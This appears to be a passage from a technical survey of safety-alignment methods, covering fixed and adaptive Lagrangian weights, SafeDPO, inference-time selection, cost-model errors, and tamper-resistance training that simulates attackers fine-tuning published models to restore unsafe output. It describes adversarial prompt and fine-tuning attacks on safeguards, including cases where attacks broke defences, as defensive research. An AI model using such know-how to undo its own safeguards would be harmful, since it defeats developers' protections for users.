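If the best $\lambda$ depends only on the reference model's answers and their scores, it need not be adjusted during training. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them, and minimised the dual function on those scores. They then trained the language model once, with $\lambda$ fixed, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

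Across eight safety margins, the improvement that the dual function predicted closely matched the improvement measured in the trained models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, these models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than models trained with the other methods tested, including the first-round Safe RLHF model. So a fixed weight can work well if the developer calculates it properly.

The calculation needs many answers per prompt. The estimated $\lambda$ settled after about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than 100 answers per prompt, especially for strict limits. A strict limit relies on safe answers that the reference model seldom gives, and a small sample probably misses many of them.

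Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduced the number of models to train from three (reward, cost and language model) to two. Setting $\lambda=0$ in the closed-form solution and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model trained for helpfulness alone. Comparing its probabilities with the reference model's therefore reveals which of two answers has the higher reward. Du and colleagues train such a model first, then use it to train the final model on the harm rankings.

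One version keeps $\lambda$ fixed at a whole number from 1 to 4. Another starts from the model with $\lambda=2$ and adjusts $\lambda$ for 20 steps, which takes less than an hour but needs an outside cost model. Du and colleagues report that this adaptive version clearly improved on its starting point. Beaver-v3 still did better than both versions on the main safety test, although it needed much more memory to train. Huang and colleagues had compared their method only with the first-round model, so the extra rounds of data may matter more than how the developer sets $\lambda$.

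Du and colleagues also prove that the reward shortfall and the violation of the limit shrink with more data and more rounds. The proof concerns a model picked at random from all the rounds, so an individual model may still break the limit. Another difficulty is that they chose their limit, 1.495, because it gave a good balance between helpfulness and safety. A threshold chosen this way serves as a tuning weight and no longer represents how much harm is acceptable.

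### Penalties that stop at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for returning to a fixed weight, but with a penalty only on the excess over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\max\{0,\;\mathbb{E}[c]-h\}$$

In the two-answer example, an ordinary weighted sum with $\lambda=4$ lowers the unsafe probability to 1.8%, well below the developer's 10% limit. The rectified penalty gives exactly 10%, because lowering the probability further does not reduce the penalty. Any weight above $\ln 9$ gives the same result, so the weight only has to be large enough. With $\lambda=1$, both methods leave the unsafe probability at 27%.

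The guarantee follows from comparing the solution with the best model that respects the limit. That model has no penalty, so the solution's penalty cannot exceed its extra reward. If average rewards differ by at most $R$, the excess is at most $R/\lambda$. For example, when $R$ is 10, a weight $\lambda$ of 1,000 keeps the excess to at most 0.01. Pandit and colleagues state the condition with the largest absolute reward in place of $R$, which is sufficient if rewards are never negative. If rewards can be negative, the necessary weight can be twice what their condition gives.

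In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight and don't calculate the bound, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a particular level of safety for their trained models. The theorem also assumes that training finds the global optimum. Human judges preferred their models in about 60% of comparisons with existing methods, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But they also replaced the cost model, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed to this result.

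They object that a Lagrangian method guarantees only that an average over several models meets the limit. This is a fair criticism of Du and colleagues' theorem, but it doesn't apply to the exact problem above, where each $\lambda$ has one best model and the right $\lambda$ gives a model that meets the limit.

Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, in *L3Ms*, use logarithmic barriers instead of a rectified penalty, and enforce minimum scores gradually over the course of training.

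### Excluding unsafe answers completely

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the limit that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, which requires every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Under this limit, the best model gives unsafe answers a probability of zero and reweights the safe ones by their rewards. No finite $\lambda$ can do this in the two-answer example, where even reducing the unsafe answer's probability to 1% would require a $\lambda$ of 4.6.

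Kim and colleagues' training method is simpler than the theory suggests, because it needs no reward model, cost model or multiplier. If the more helpful of two answers is safe, they keep the pair unchanged. If only the less helpful answer is safe, they swap the labels so that training favours it. If both are unsafe, they discard the pair. Ordinary DPO on the altered data then has the exclusion rule as its target. An optional margin widens the gap between safe and unsafe answers.

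The theory assumes that the reference model has at least some minimum probability of giving a safe answer to every prompt. A finite set of labelled pairs can't teach a network to avoid every unsafe answer, so the trained model may miss the target of zero. The method also discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe, and these may well come from the prompts that most need attention.

### Setting the price when the model answers

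The multiplier can also do its work after training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged, generate 20 answers to a prompt and return the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. They calculated $\lambda$ in advance from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, different limits gave these results:

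| Limit on average cost | Multiplier λ | Average cost measured |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

The penalty weight needed to meet the safety limit rises slowly at first, then more than tenfold as the limit approaches the lowest harm score the method can achieve. The method chooses among 20 answers, so it can't produce one safer than the safest of them, and the calculation shows that it can't meet a limit of −5.

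The measured costs are slightly lower than the limits require, probably because the formula assumes the model picks answers at random with probabilities that depend on their scores, whereas the method always takes the one with the best score. At a limit of −3.5, even a multiplier of zero would have been enough.

With the limit at −4, the method was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, as measured by separate reward and cost models. Of all the methods tested, Safe RLHF best balanced helpfulness and harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues also used the multiplier to steer the choice of each word, where the theory holds only approximately, and most of those versions scored poorly on helpfulness.

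Like an output filter, this selection step offers no protection once the developer has published the weights.

### Errors in the cost model

These methods use a cost model to measure whether they meet their limit. The cost models that Dai and colleagues trained in each round correctly classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test answers as safe or unsafe. They ranked pairs of answers correctly by harm about three quarters of the time.

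Pandit and colleagues argue that training on rankings causes some of the errors. Five answers to a prompt give ten pairs but only five safety labels, so training a model to rank one safe answer as worse than another can push the lower-ranked answer's score over the safety boundary. They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model was sensitive to alarming words. It rated a harmless answer to a novelist unsafe, at 0.80, although the answer said only that picking a lock realistically requires a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. Their own classifier, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, gave the same answer 0.05.

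Dai and colleagues had found the opposite. Harmlessness improved much less when they replaced their cost model with a plain safety classifier. The two results came from different data and classifiers, so they don't settle which kind of training is better. Mistakes like the one about the lock matter for fidelity, because a model trained against such scores will learn to avoid harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

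Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the cost model cause only small violations of the limit. But they measure those errors on the reference model's answers, and training moves the language model towards answers the reference model gave less often.

Language models used as judges also make mistakes. In tests by Chittepu and colleagues, changing $\lambda$ had almost no effect on GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the selected answers. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models, so it seems to have rated overall quality both times.

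### A constraint for each example or the worst case

Rezkellah and Dakhmouche (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Meets Adversarial Robustness via Constrained Interventions on LLMs*, compared several ways of making small changes to a language model's weights so that adversarial prompts fail. Their max–min version searches for a change of limited size that makes harmful words as unlikely as possible under the worst prompt. Their per-example version takes one adversarial prompt and a list of forbidden concepts, each represented by a vector, and makes the smallest change that keeps a layer's output at least a distance $m$ from every vector.

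For one concept, the per-example problem has a solution that needs no training. Let $W$ be the layer's weights, $u$ its input, $k$ the forbidden vector, and $q=Wu-k$ the difference between the output and that vector. The change is

$$\Delta W=\frac{\max\{0,\;m-\|q\|\}}{\|u\|^2}\;\frac{q\,u^{\top}}{\|q\|}$$

If the output is closer than $m$ to the forbidden vector, the method moves it directly away until the distance is exactly $m$. With several forbidden concepts, it repeatedly corrects the worst violation.

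Attack success rates, in per cent, fell for all three models tested:

| Model | HarmBench, before | HarmBench, after | Forbidden words, before | Forbidden words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0 | 0.0 | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.0 | 5.9 | 90.0 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 22.0 | 2.5 | 85.3 | 30.5 |

HarmBench is a standard collection of harmful requests. The other test uses a list of words that Rezkellah and Dakhmouche compiled themselves. On that list, adding a reminder to Llama's instructions did better in two of three versions, with success rates of 2% and 3%.

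The paper reports that the per-example version performed better than the max–min version and required less computation, and that the max–min version barely improved on the undefended model. But it gives no success rates or running times for the max–min version, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The max–min version may have failed because its search for the worst prompt was poor, in which case we could conclude little from this about worst-case training in general.

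The test has other weaknesses as a guide for published models. An attack counted as successful only if the model produced the exact target word or sentence, and the word list includes ordinary words such as "justice", "fear" and "sentence". Rezkellah and Dakhmouche did not measure performance on benign prompts. They report the defence's running time per test case, about 20 seconds for Llama, which suggests they calculated a new weight change for each attack. A developer, however, has to publish one set of weights before seeing any attack.

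Their attacker changes only the prompt, and none of the methods in this section simulates someone who retrains the weights. The closed-form solution suggests that such an attacker is a concern. With a finite $\lambda$, the ideal defended model only reweights the reference model's probabilities, so every unsafe answer that was possible before is still possible. In the two-answer example, the defence lowers the unsafe probability from 50% to 10%, and an attacker only has to reverse that shift. Rosati and colleagues showed that the number of fine-tuning steps this takes also depends on the weights. In the terms of the Patronus problem, these methods train against an attack set $\Phi$ that contains only the procedure that leaves the model unchanged.

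## How is the attacker's fine-tuning included in the defender's training?

A developer who expects people to retrain the published model can rehearse the retraining before release. The computer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on unsafe data as an attacker would, and measures how much unsafe ability the copy has gained. It then changes the original so that the same attack would gain less. This gives an optimisation problem with two levels:

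$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,L_{res}\bigl(\phi(\theta)\bigr)+\lambda\,L_{pr}(\theta)$$

$$\phi(\theta)=\theta_K,\qquad \theta_k=\theta_{k-1}-\eta\,\nabla L_{att}(\theta_{k-1}),\qquad \theta_0=\theta$$

The second line is the inner loop, in which a simulated attacker takes $K$ steps to reduce the loss $L_{att}$ on unsafe data. The first line is the outer loop, in which the defender makes its update. The resistance loss $L_{res}$ is low when the attacked copy is still bad at producing unsafe content. $L_{pr}$ is the preservation loss on benign data.

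Researchers adapted this scheme from a meta-learning method called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for starting weights that let a model learn a new task well in a few steps of fine-tuning. A defender instead wants starting weights from which fine-tuning on unsafe data works poorly.

### One training round

In Patronus, Li and colleagues repeat the following round:

1. Draw an attack at random. It has one of two update rules (momentum or Adam), one of four step sizes from 0.00005 to 0.01, and one of seven batch sizes from 4 to 30 images, which makes 56 combinations.
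2. Copy the module and fine-tune the copy for 20 steps, each on a new batch of unsafe images.
3. After every step, test the copy on a separate batch of unsafe images and measure how far its output is from a blank one. Add up the 20 results to get the resistance loss.
4. Test the original module on benign images to get the preservation loss.
5. Weight the two losses with MGDA, the gradient-balancing rule described earlier, update the original and throw the copy away.

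Training runs for 1,500 rounds on the decoder and then 1,500 on the U-Net. Each module therefore goes through 30,000 simulated attack steps for 1,500 real updates, and the simulated attacker never fine-tunes both modules together. The images in step 3 have to differ from those in step 2 because otherwise the defence might only stop the copy from learning those particular images.

The sum in step 3 starts after the attacker's first step, so it leaves out the model before fine-tuning, although the attack set $\Phi$ formally includes it. Li and colleagues address prompting without fine-tuning in an earlier training stage. They train the decoder for 1,200 steps to return a blank image when given the compressed version of an unsafe image, and to reproduce benign images as usual. The compressed images that the diffusion module generates differ somewhat from compressed photographs, so they also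 caption their training images automatically, run the captions through the diffusion module and train the decoder on the results. The U-Net starts from a version that they have already trained to predict zero noise in unsafe images.

### From raising the attacker's loss to fixed targets

The obvious resistance loss is the attacker's loss with a minus sign, so that the defender maximises what the attacker minimises. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) used this loss on a very small language model that read professional biographies. They wanted it to keep recognising each person's profession but be hard to fine-tune for recognising gender. They first replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even a model with random weights needed only ten examples to learn to recognise gender. In each round, the outer update lowered the loss on professions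 and raised the attacker's loss on gender, averaged over the steps of the simulated attack.

Henderson and colleagues also strengthened the simulated attacker during training by improving its final layer and step size from round to round. Without this simulation, raising the loss of the unattacked model had no visible effect on later fine-tuning. Simulating 16 steps held back attackers who took up to 1,000.

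With only two possible answers, however, a model can have a very high loss and still reveal the information. Suppose it assigns a probability of 1% to the correct gender every time. Its average loss is 4.6, far worse than the 0.69 of a model that guesses, but anyone who swaps its answers has a nearly perfect classifier. Henderson and colleagues prevented this by adjusting the attacked copy's outputs in the attacker's favour before measuring the loss. In this example, the adjustment swaps the answers back and the loss drops to 0.01, so the defender gains nothing from reversing them. The best the defender can do is make the copy guess. In their tests, the adjustment improved the defence modestly.

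In SOPHON, Deng and colleagues extended the method to larger image classifiers and to diffusion models, with 50 simulated steps per attack. Some of the simulated attackers start from the whole model, while others first reset its last layer. Deng and colleagues identified a second problem with maximising the loss. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, whose gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size $1-\hat y$, where $\hat y$ is the probability the model gives that class. In ordinary training $\hat y$ rises towards 1, so the gradient shrinks and training settles down, but a defender pushes $\hat y$ towards 0, which makes the gradient grow.

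They replaced cross-entropy with losses whose gradients shrink as the defender succeeds. One is $-\log(1-\hat y)$, whose gradient has size $\hat y$, the probability of the correct class. When that probability falls from 50% to 1%, this gradient shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01, while the cross-entropy gradient grows from 0.5 to 0.99. Another loss pulls the model towards giving all classes the same probability. It needs no labels, so it blocks every classification task on the protected images, whereas the first blocks only the task the labels describe. A developer who wanted to prevent racial profiling from faces but allow other uses of the same photographs would need the first loss.

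Diffusion models have an even worse problem, because the squared error between predicted noise $\hat z$ and real noise $z$ has no upper limit. A defender can keep raising it by making the network predict larger and larger noise. Deng and colleagues minimise the size of the prediction instead:

$$L_{res}=\|\hat z\|^2$$

This loss has a definite end point, where the network predicts no noise. The squared error there is about 1 because the noise has a variance of 1. The defended model's error on faces was 0.990 before any attack.

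The written objective contains a weight for the benign loss, but the training procedure doesn't use it. Training alternates one update against simulated attacks with one update on benign data, and the relative sizes of these steps (0.0003 and 0.0005) act as the weight instead. In practice, this is another fixed penalty, with no tolerance on the benign loss to correct it.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applies the same two loops to a language model with 8 billion weights. Its method, TAR (tampering attack resistance), also begins with an ordinary safeguard. This safeguard scrambles the model's internal representations of dangerous text for hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by pushing them towards fixed random vectors. TAR then trains the model for 750 rounds against simulated attacks of 64 steps each. The preservation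 loss combines the normal training loss on benign text with a penalty for any change in the model's internal representations of that text.

Tamirisa and colleagues compared two resistance losses and plotted the attacker's progress. With negated cross-entropy, the defended model learned to make the attacker's loss explode in the first few steps, but the loss soon fell and stayed low. Averaging the loss over the attack can reward this behaviour. If the loss is 200 at the first of 16 measurements and 1 at the other 15, the average is 13.4, which counts as better for the defender than a steady 10, even though the attacker succeeds only in the first case.

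Tamirisa and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The defender tries to keep entropy high after the attack. Entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.8 for a vocabulary of 128,000, so one very large value can't make up for low values later. By the end of training with this loss, the simulated attacker made little progress at any of its 64 steps. They had also capped the cross-entropy in this comparison, and the attacker still recovered, so the maximum can't be the full explanation. They suggest that high entropy directly obstructs the fall in cross-entropy that the attacker needs.

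Training for high entropy would make the model produce gibberish when it should refuse a harmful request. For refusal, the defender instead uses the DPO loss, which is low when the attacked copy of the model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

Patronus applies these ideas to a complete text-to-image system. Li and colleagues first write the problem as a maximisation of the attacker's error and report that it is hard to make it converge. They then replace it with

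$$\min_\theta\; D\bigl(\phi(\theta),\,\mathbf{0}\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the attacked model's output on unsafe data and a blank output. For the U-Net, this is the same loss as in SOPHON, the size of the predicted noise. For the decoder, a separate network extracts features from the decoded image and from an all-zero image, and $D$ measures the difference between them. According to Li and colleagues, this does less harm to benign images than forcing every pixel to zero.

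A surrogate loss of this kind is easier to minimise, but it is stricter than the developer needs. Blank, blurred, unrelated and decent images are all safe, so requiring one particular failure rules out other safe models, some of which might have performed better on benign prompts.

### The first-order approximation

To update the original model, the defender needs to know how a small change in its weights would affect the copy after the attack. The change passes through every step of the attacker's fine-tuning. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

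$$\nabla_{\theta_0}L_{res}(\theta_K)=(I-\eta H_0)(I-\eta H_1)\cdots(I-\eta H_{K-1})\,\nabla L_{res}(\theta_K)$$

where $H_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss at step $k$, which describes how the loss curves in each direction. Calculating the product requires the computer to keep a record of the whole attack in memory and work back through it. That is manageable for the small model in *Self-Destructing Models* and very expensive for a model with billions of weights.

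SOPHON, TAR and Patronus therefore use the first-order approximation, which drops all the bracketed terms. The defender calculates the gradient at the attacked weights $\theta_K$ and applies it to the original weights $\theta_0$. This treats the attack as a fixed shift that does not depend on the starting weights.

A quadratic loss shows how much this leaves out. Let the attacker's loss be $\theta^2/2$, which has a curvature of 1, and let the step size be 0.1. Every step multiplies $\theta$ by 0.9, so after 20 steps it has shrunk by a factor of

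$$0.9^{20}\approx0.12$$

If the defender moves the starting point by 1, the end point moves by 0.12. The exact gradient includes this factor but the approximation omits it, so the approximation overstates the effect of the defender's update about eightfold. When there is only one curvature, the approximate gradient still has the right direction. But in a weighted sum of resistance and benign loss, omitting the factor gives resistance about eight times as much weight relative to the benign loss as it has in the developer's formula.

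When the loss curves more in some directions than in others, the direction of the update changes as well. Suppose there are two weights, both starting at 1, with curvatures of 1 and 0.1, and the defender wants to raise the attacker's final loss:

| Curvature | Share of the starting distance left after 20 steps | Gradient by the approximation | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.122 | 0.015 |
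| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.082 | 0.067 |

The approximation weights the steep direction about 1.5 times as heavily as the flat one, whereas the exact gradient weights the flat direction 4.5 times as heavily as the steep one. The exact gradient makes more sense for a defender, because the attacker quickly undoes changes in the steep direction but is slow to undo those in the flat direction.

The approximation is more accurate for short attacks and small steps, because every bracket is then close to 1. With a step size of 0.01 in the first example, the factor after 20 steps would be 0.82. Patronus draws step sizes that differ by a factor of 200, so the accuracy must vary greatly between simulated attacks. Patronus also adds up the losses after each of the 20 steps. In the first example, the exact gradient would multiply the first step's contribution by 0.9 and the last step's by 0.12, whereas the approximation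 leaves both unchanged.

Even with this shortcut, TAR needs a lot of computation and memory. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. To save computation, they treated the points along one 64-step attack as separate attacks of different lengths, and measured the resistance loss only at some of them, for instance every fourth step. In their tests, longer simulated attacks protected the model for more steps of real fine-tuning, so the available memory and time limit the defence's strength.

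### Random attacks give an average

Each round of Patronus reduces the resistance loss for one randomly drawn attack. Over many rounds, these updates follow the average gradient, which is also the gradient of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\bigl[\nabla_\theta L_{res}(\phi(\theta))\bigr]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\bigl[L_{res}(\phi(\theta))\bigr]$$

Training therefore minimises the average over $\Phi$ rather than the worst case. Henderson and colleagues define the attacker as someone who searches for the best procedure, but they also train against sampled procedures. TAR's objective is written as an average.

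Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.02 for 55 of the 56 attack settings in Patronus and raises it by 1 for the last. The total falls by 0.1, so the update counts as an improvement in training, even though an attacker who tries every setting is better off than before. To minimise the worst case, the defender would have to run all 56 attacks in every round and update against the most successful one, which would take 1,120 simulated steps per round instead of 20. As a compromise, the defender could draw five attacks and update against the most successful of those, which would take 100 steps.

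The resistance loss also averages over the steps within each attack. A real attacker can save the model during training and keep the version that works best.

Tamirisa and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they tested early versions of TAR, and they added the attacks that broke those versions to the training. One version had not been trained against a certain two-stage attack. Its fine-tuned copies answered an average of 44.9% of hazardous biology questions correctly across 26 attacks, but 58.7% after the two-stage attack, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding a 64-step simulation of that attack to the training lowered the average to 35.2% and the two-stage figure to 29.7%, even though the real attack ran for 500 steps. Evidently, a defender can repair a weakness this way, but only after finding it.

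### Other methods for image models

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) applied the two-level problem to text-to-image models before SOPHON and Patronus. It aims to stop people from fine-tuning a model to copy an artist's style, restore an erased concept or learn a new subject from a few pictures. IMMA maximises the attacker's loss and simulates only one attack step per round, which is too few to train an attacker from scratch, so the attacker continues from where it stopped in the previous round. Where the attacker and the defender train the same weights, the defender also starts its update from the attacked values instead of restoring the originals. Both choices improved protection in Zheng and Yeh's tests.

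IMMA changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text influences the image. This restriction may limit the damage to the model's benign outputs, but the training procedure includes no loss on benign images and does not measure that damage.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, set out to correct this. They also describe their method as a two-level problem, but their inner level is training on benign images, and no step of the algorithm simulates an attacker. Training alternates between a benign update of the whole U-Net and an update of the cross-attention layers against unsafe content. They argue that the order helps. If $a$ and $b$ are the two step sizes, a benign step on $L_{pr}$ followed by a step on the unsafe-content loss $L_{imm}$ gives approximately

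$$\theta-a\,\nabla L_{pr}-b\,\nabla L_{imm}+ab\,\nabla^2L_{imm}\,\nabla L_{pr}$$

and Abdalla and colleagues credit the last term with coordinating the two goals. But the same kind of term appears whenever training takes two gradient steps one after the other, as in SOPHON, and it contains the product of two small step sizes. Unless the curvature is very high, it's unlikely to make much difference.

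Abdalla and colleagues' loss against unsafe content has two parts. The first maximises the error in predicting noise, the unbounded quantity that Deng and colleagues avoided. The second, representation noising, pushes each layer's output towards random noise with the same mean and variance whenever the input is unsafe. They added it because a network can produce bad final images while its inner layers still hold the information needed to draw good ones, and fine-tuning could then restore the concept quickly. Later layers cannot recover information about the input that the inner layers have lost, so removing it from the inner layers also removes it from the output.

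That is a reasonable argument for changing more than the output, but it doesn't show that the result will resist fine-tuning. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison of filtered and unfiltered language models, a change to the weights that took little compute removed the filtered model's advantage.

Meta-unlearning goes back to a simulated attacker and gives fine-tuning a side effect. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, note that an erased concept returns easily partly because the model still knows related harmless ones. A model that can draw skin has a head start in relearning nudity. They therefore train the model so that fine-tuning on unsafe images also destroys this related knowledge. Besides an ordinary erasure loss, they minimise

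$$-L_u(\theta_K)-\zeta\,\bigl[L_b(\theta_K)-L_b(\theta)\bigr]$$

where $L_u$ and $L_b$ are the errors in predicting noise on unsafe and benign images, $\theta_K$ are the attacked weights, and $\zeta$ is a weight chosen by hand. The first term makes the attack fail. The second rewards the defender if the attack makes benign images worse.

For an attack of one small step, Gao and colleagues simplify this to

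$$-L_u+\eta\,\|g_u\|^2+\eta\,\zeta\;g_u\cdot g_b$$

with $g_u$ and $g_b$ the gradients of the two errors at the original weights. Minimising the second term flattens the loss on unsafe images around the published weights, so that an attacker's first steps achieve little. Minimising the third makes the two gradients point in opposing directions. If $g_u=(1,0)$ and $g_b=(-1,1)$, an attack step of size 0.1 lowers the unsafe error by 0.1 and raises the benign error by 0.1. Methods such as MGDA try to find a way around such conflicts during training, whereas meta-unlearning creates one deliberately for the attacker to run into.

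Gao and colleagues call this formula a first-order approximation, but they use it only to explain the method. Their training uses the exact gradient through the attacker's steps, which makes it slow and means it needs a lot of memory.

The built-in conflict could also hurt people with harmless aims. Fine-tuning the model on medical photographs, for example, might trigger the same destruction, which the usual fidelity limit wouldn't detect. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk with TAR, whose models lose their general abilities if hazardous text contaminates the fine-tuning data. Their models could still learn from clean data. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biology-protected model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

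### Hardening without a simulated attacker

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, try to avoid the inner loop's computation altogether. Their method adds a short hardening stage to a model that has already had a concept erased. This stage is meant to prevent accidental revival, in which the erased concept comes back after the user fine-tunes the model on pictures of something else.

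The first phase identifies what the model uses to draw things similar to the erased concept. To protect the erasure of golf balls, for example, the developer prompts the model for ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs, and records the inputs that reach each layer. The developer then uses a standard calculation to find the main directions in which these inputs vary, and keeps enough of them to cover a chosen share of the variation, usually 50% to 90%. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto those directions.

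The second phase trains the model for 100 more steps, but removes part of each layer's gradient $G$ before applying it:

$$G\;\leftarrow\;G-GP$$

If the only recorded input is $(1,0)$ and the gradient is $(3,2)$, the update uses $(0,2)$. The layer's response to $(1,0)$ stays the same because the dot product of $(0,2)$ and $(1,0)$ is zero. The hardening can therefore change the model without changing how it draws pearls and eggs, as far as the chosen directions cover them.

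Aladawi and colleagues go further and state that the projection guarantees later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. The algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because the projection restricts only the defender's 100 steps. Anyone who fine-tunes the published model uses ordinary gradients with nothing removed. The paper's results also contradict the guarantee, since the model could generate golf balls again after fine-tuning.

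The experiments covered four erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each used to erase Van Gogh's style and golf balls. After hardening, the models were fine-tuned in stages on other subjects and checked for the erased concept at ten points, numbered 0 to 9. The concept counted as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score was close to the original model's.

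Of the eight erased models, four never revived even without hardening, and one had failed to forget golf balls in the first place. That left three on which the method could show a benefit. ESD-U and ESD-X in the table are versions of Erased Stable Diffusion that change different layers. The entries give the checkpoint at which the concept returned, with the highest recognition rate in brackets:

| Erased model | No hardening | Projected gradient | Meta-unlearning |
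|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-U, Van Gogh | 6 (71.4%) | never (28.6%) | 7 (35.2%) |
| ESD-U, golf ball | 1 (75.0%) | 4 (40.0%) | never (22.5%) |
| ESD-X, golf ball | 4 (55.0%) | 4 | – |

The method prevented one revival, delayed another and made no difference to the third. The prevented revival was a narrow success, at 28.6% against a threshold of 30%. Among the four models that were already robust, the peak recognition rate fell in two, stayed at zero in one and rose from 20% to 25% in the last. Hardening didn't help where erasure had failed.

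The clearest advantage of hardening is that it took only about 6 minutes and 12 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 2 hours and more than 40 gigabytes for meta-unlearning. A developer could therefore try several settings, and would need to, because the best setting varied by concept. For Van Gogh, covering 50% or 70% of the variation prevented revival, but with 30% or 90% the style returned at checkpoint 8. For golf balls, 90% worked best. The choice of similar objects also mattered. Golf balls returned at checkpoint 4 when the similar objects looked like golf balls, and at checkpoint 2 when they were other sports balls, which share a category but look different. The table shows the best setting for each concept, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse.

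Aladawi and colleagues conclude that projection suits styles, which the network stores across many layers, and that meta-unlearning suits objects, which it stores more compactly. One style and one object are too few to establish this. It's also unclear how much the projection contributes. For models erased with ESD, the hardening stage consists of 100 further erasure steps, which might delay revival even without the projection, and the comparisons don't test this. The weaker result for Van Gogh at 30% coverage suggests that the projection has some effect.

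For the other erasure methods, the hardening stage trains on the similar objects themselves. This partly defeats the purpose of the design, because the gradient of a layer's weights lies in the directions of that layer's inputs. The projection removes those directions, so much of the update disappears.

The experiments did not test unsafe content or deliberate fine-tuning on the erased concept, and the paper's main results do not include a score for benign image quality. For a developer worried about malicious fine-tuning, the method is at most an easy addition to a defence that simulates the attacker.

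## Why can the training fail to converge?

Ordinary training lowers one loss, and with small enough steps it usually settles on some model, though not necessarily the best one. Training a defence is less predictable because it involves two pairs of opposing updates. The model's update lowers the Lagrangian while the multiplier's update raises it, and the simulated attacker's fine-tuning restores unsafe output while the defender's update suppresses it. In such problems, which mathematicians call games, each update can improve its own objective while the pair circles the solution or moves away from it.

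### Why the updates go round in circles

The simplest example is

$$\min_x\max_y\;xy$$

whose solution is $x=y=0$. A gradient step of size 0.1 on both numbers at once gives

$$x^+=x-0.1\,y,\qquad y^+=y+0.1\,x$$

and after squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

$$(x^+)^2+(y^+)^2=1.01\,(x^2+y^2)$$

Every step therefore increases the squared distance from the solution by 1%. The pair spirals outward. Each turn takes about 63 steps and leaves the pair more than a third further from the solution. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that gradient steps diverge on this problem. Smaller steps only slow the spiral, and *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) notes that the pair can spiral outward even when the steps shrink towards zero. Updating $y$ after $x$, using the new $x$, keeps the distance bounded but doesn't bring the pair to the solution.

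The multiplier can behave in the same way. Let $x$ be the amount by which the fidelity loss exceeds the tolerance, and suppose that near the solution each extra unit of lost fidelity removes $\lambda^*$ units of unsafe output. The Lagrangian is then

$$U_0-\lambda^*x+\lambda x=U_0+(\lambda-\lambda^*)\,x$$

which is the same game with $y=\lambda-\lambda^*$. If the model has lost too much fidelity, $\lambda$ rises for as long as the excess lasts, so it peaks just as the model gets back to the tolerance. The high multiplier then pushes the model past that point, and it becomes more permissive than it needs to be. By the time $\lambda$ has come down, the model is on its way to being too cautious again. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary step could publish either version.

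*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. It also finds that the problem gets worse when a network produces a separate multiplier for each situation, partly because the network can penalise safe situations that resemble dangerous ones. A developer who set a separate limit for every benign prompt might have the same problem with prompts about swimmers, which can resemble unsafe ones.

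### Separate step sizes

Real losses usually curve, and the right kind of curvature damps the swings. In the one-dial model, with a tolerance of 0.04, let the dial take one gradient step of size 0.01 for every correction to $\lambda$. Near the solution, the outcome depends on the multiplier's step size $\beta$:

| Multiplier step β | Behaviour near the solution |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | No swings |
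| Between 1.6 and 62 | Swings that die out |
| Above about 62 | Swings that grow |

Slowing the multiplier therefore makes the training converge here, but it takes many steps. The remaining error halves about every 17 steps with $\beta=1.5$ and about every 425 steps with $\beta=0.1$.

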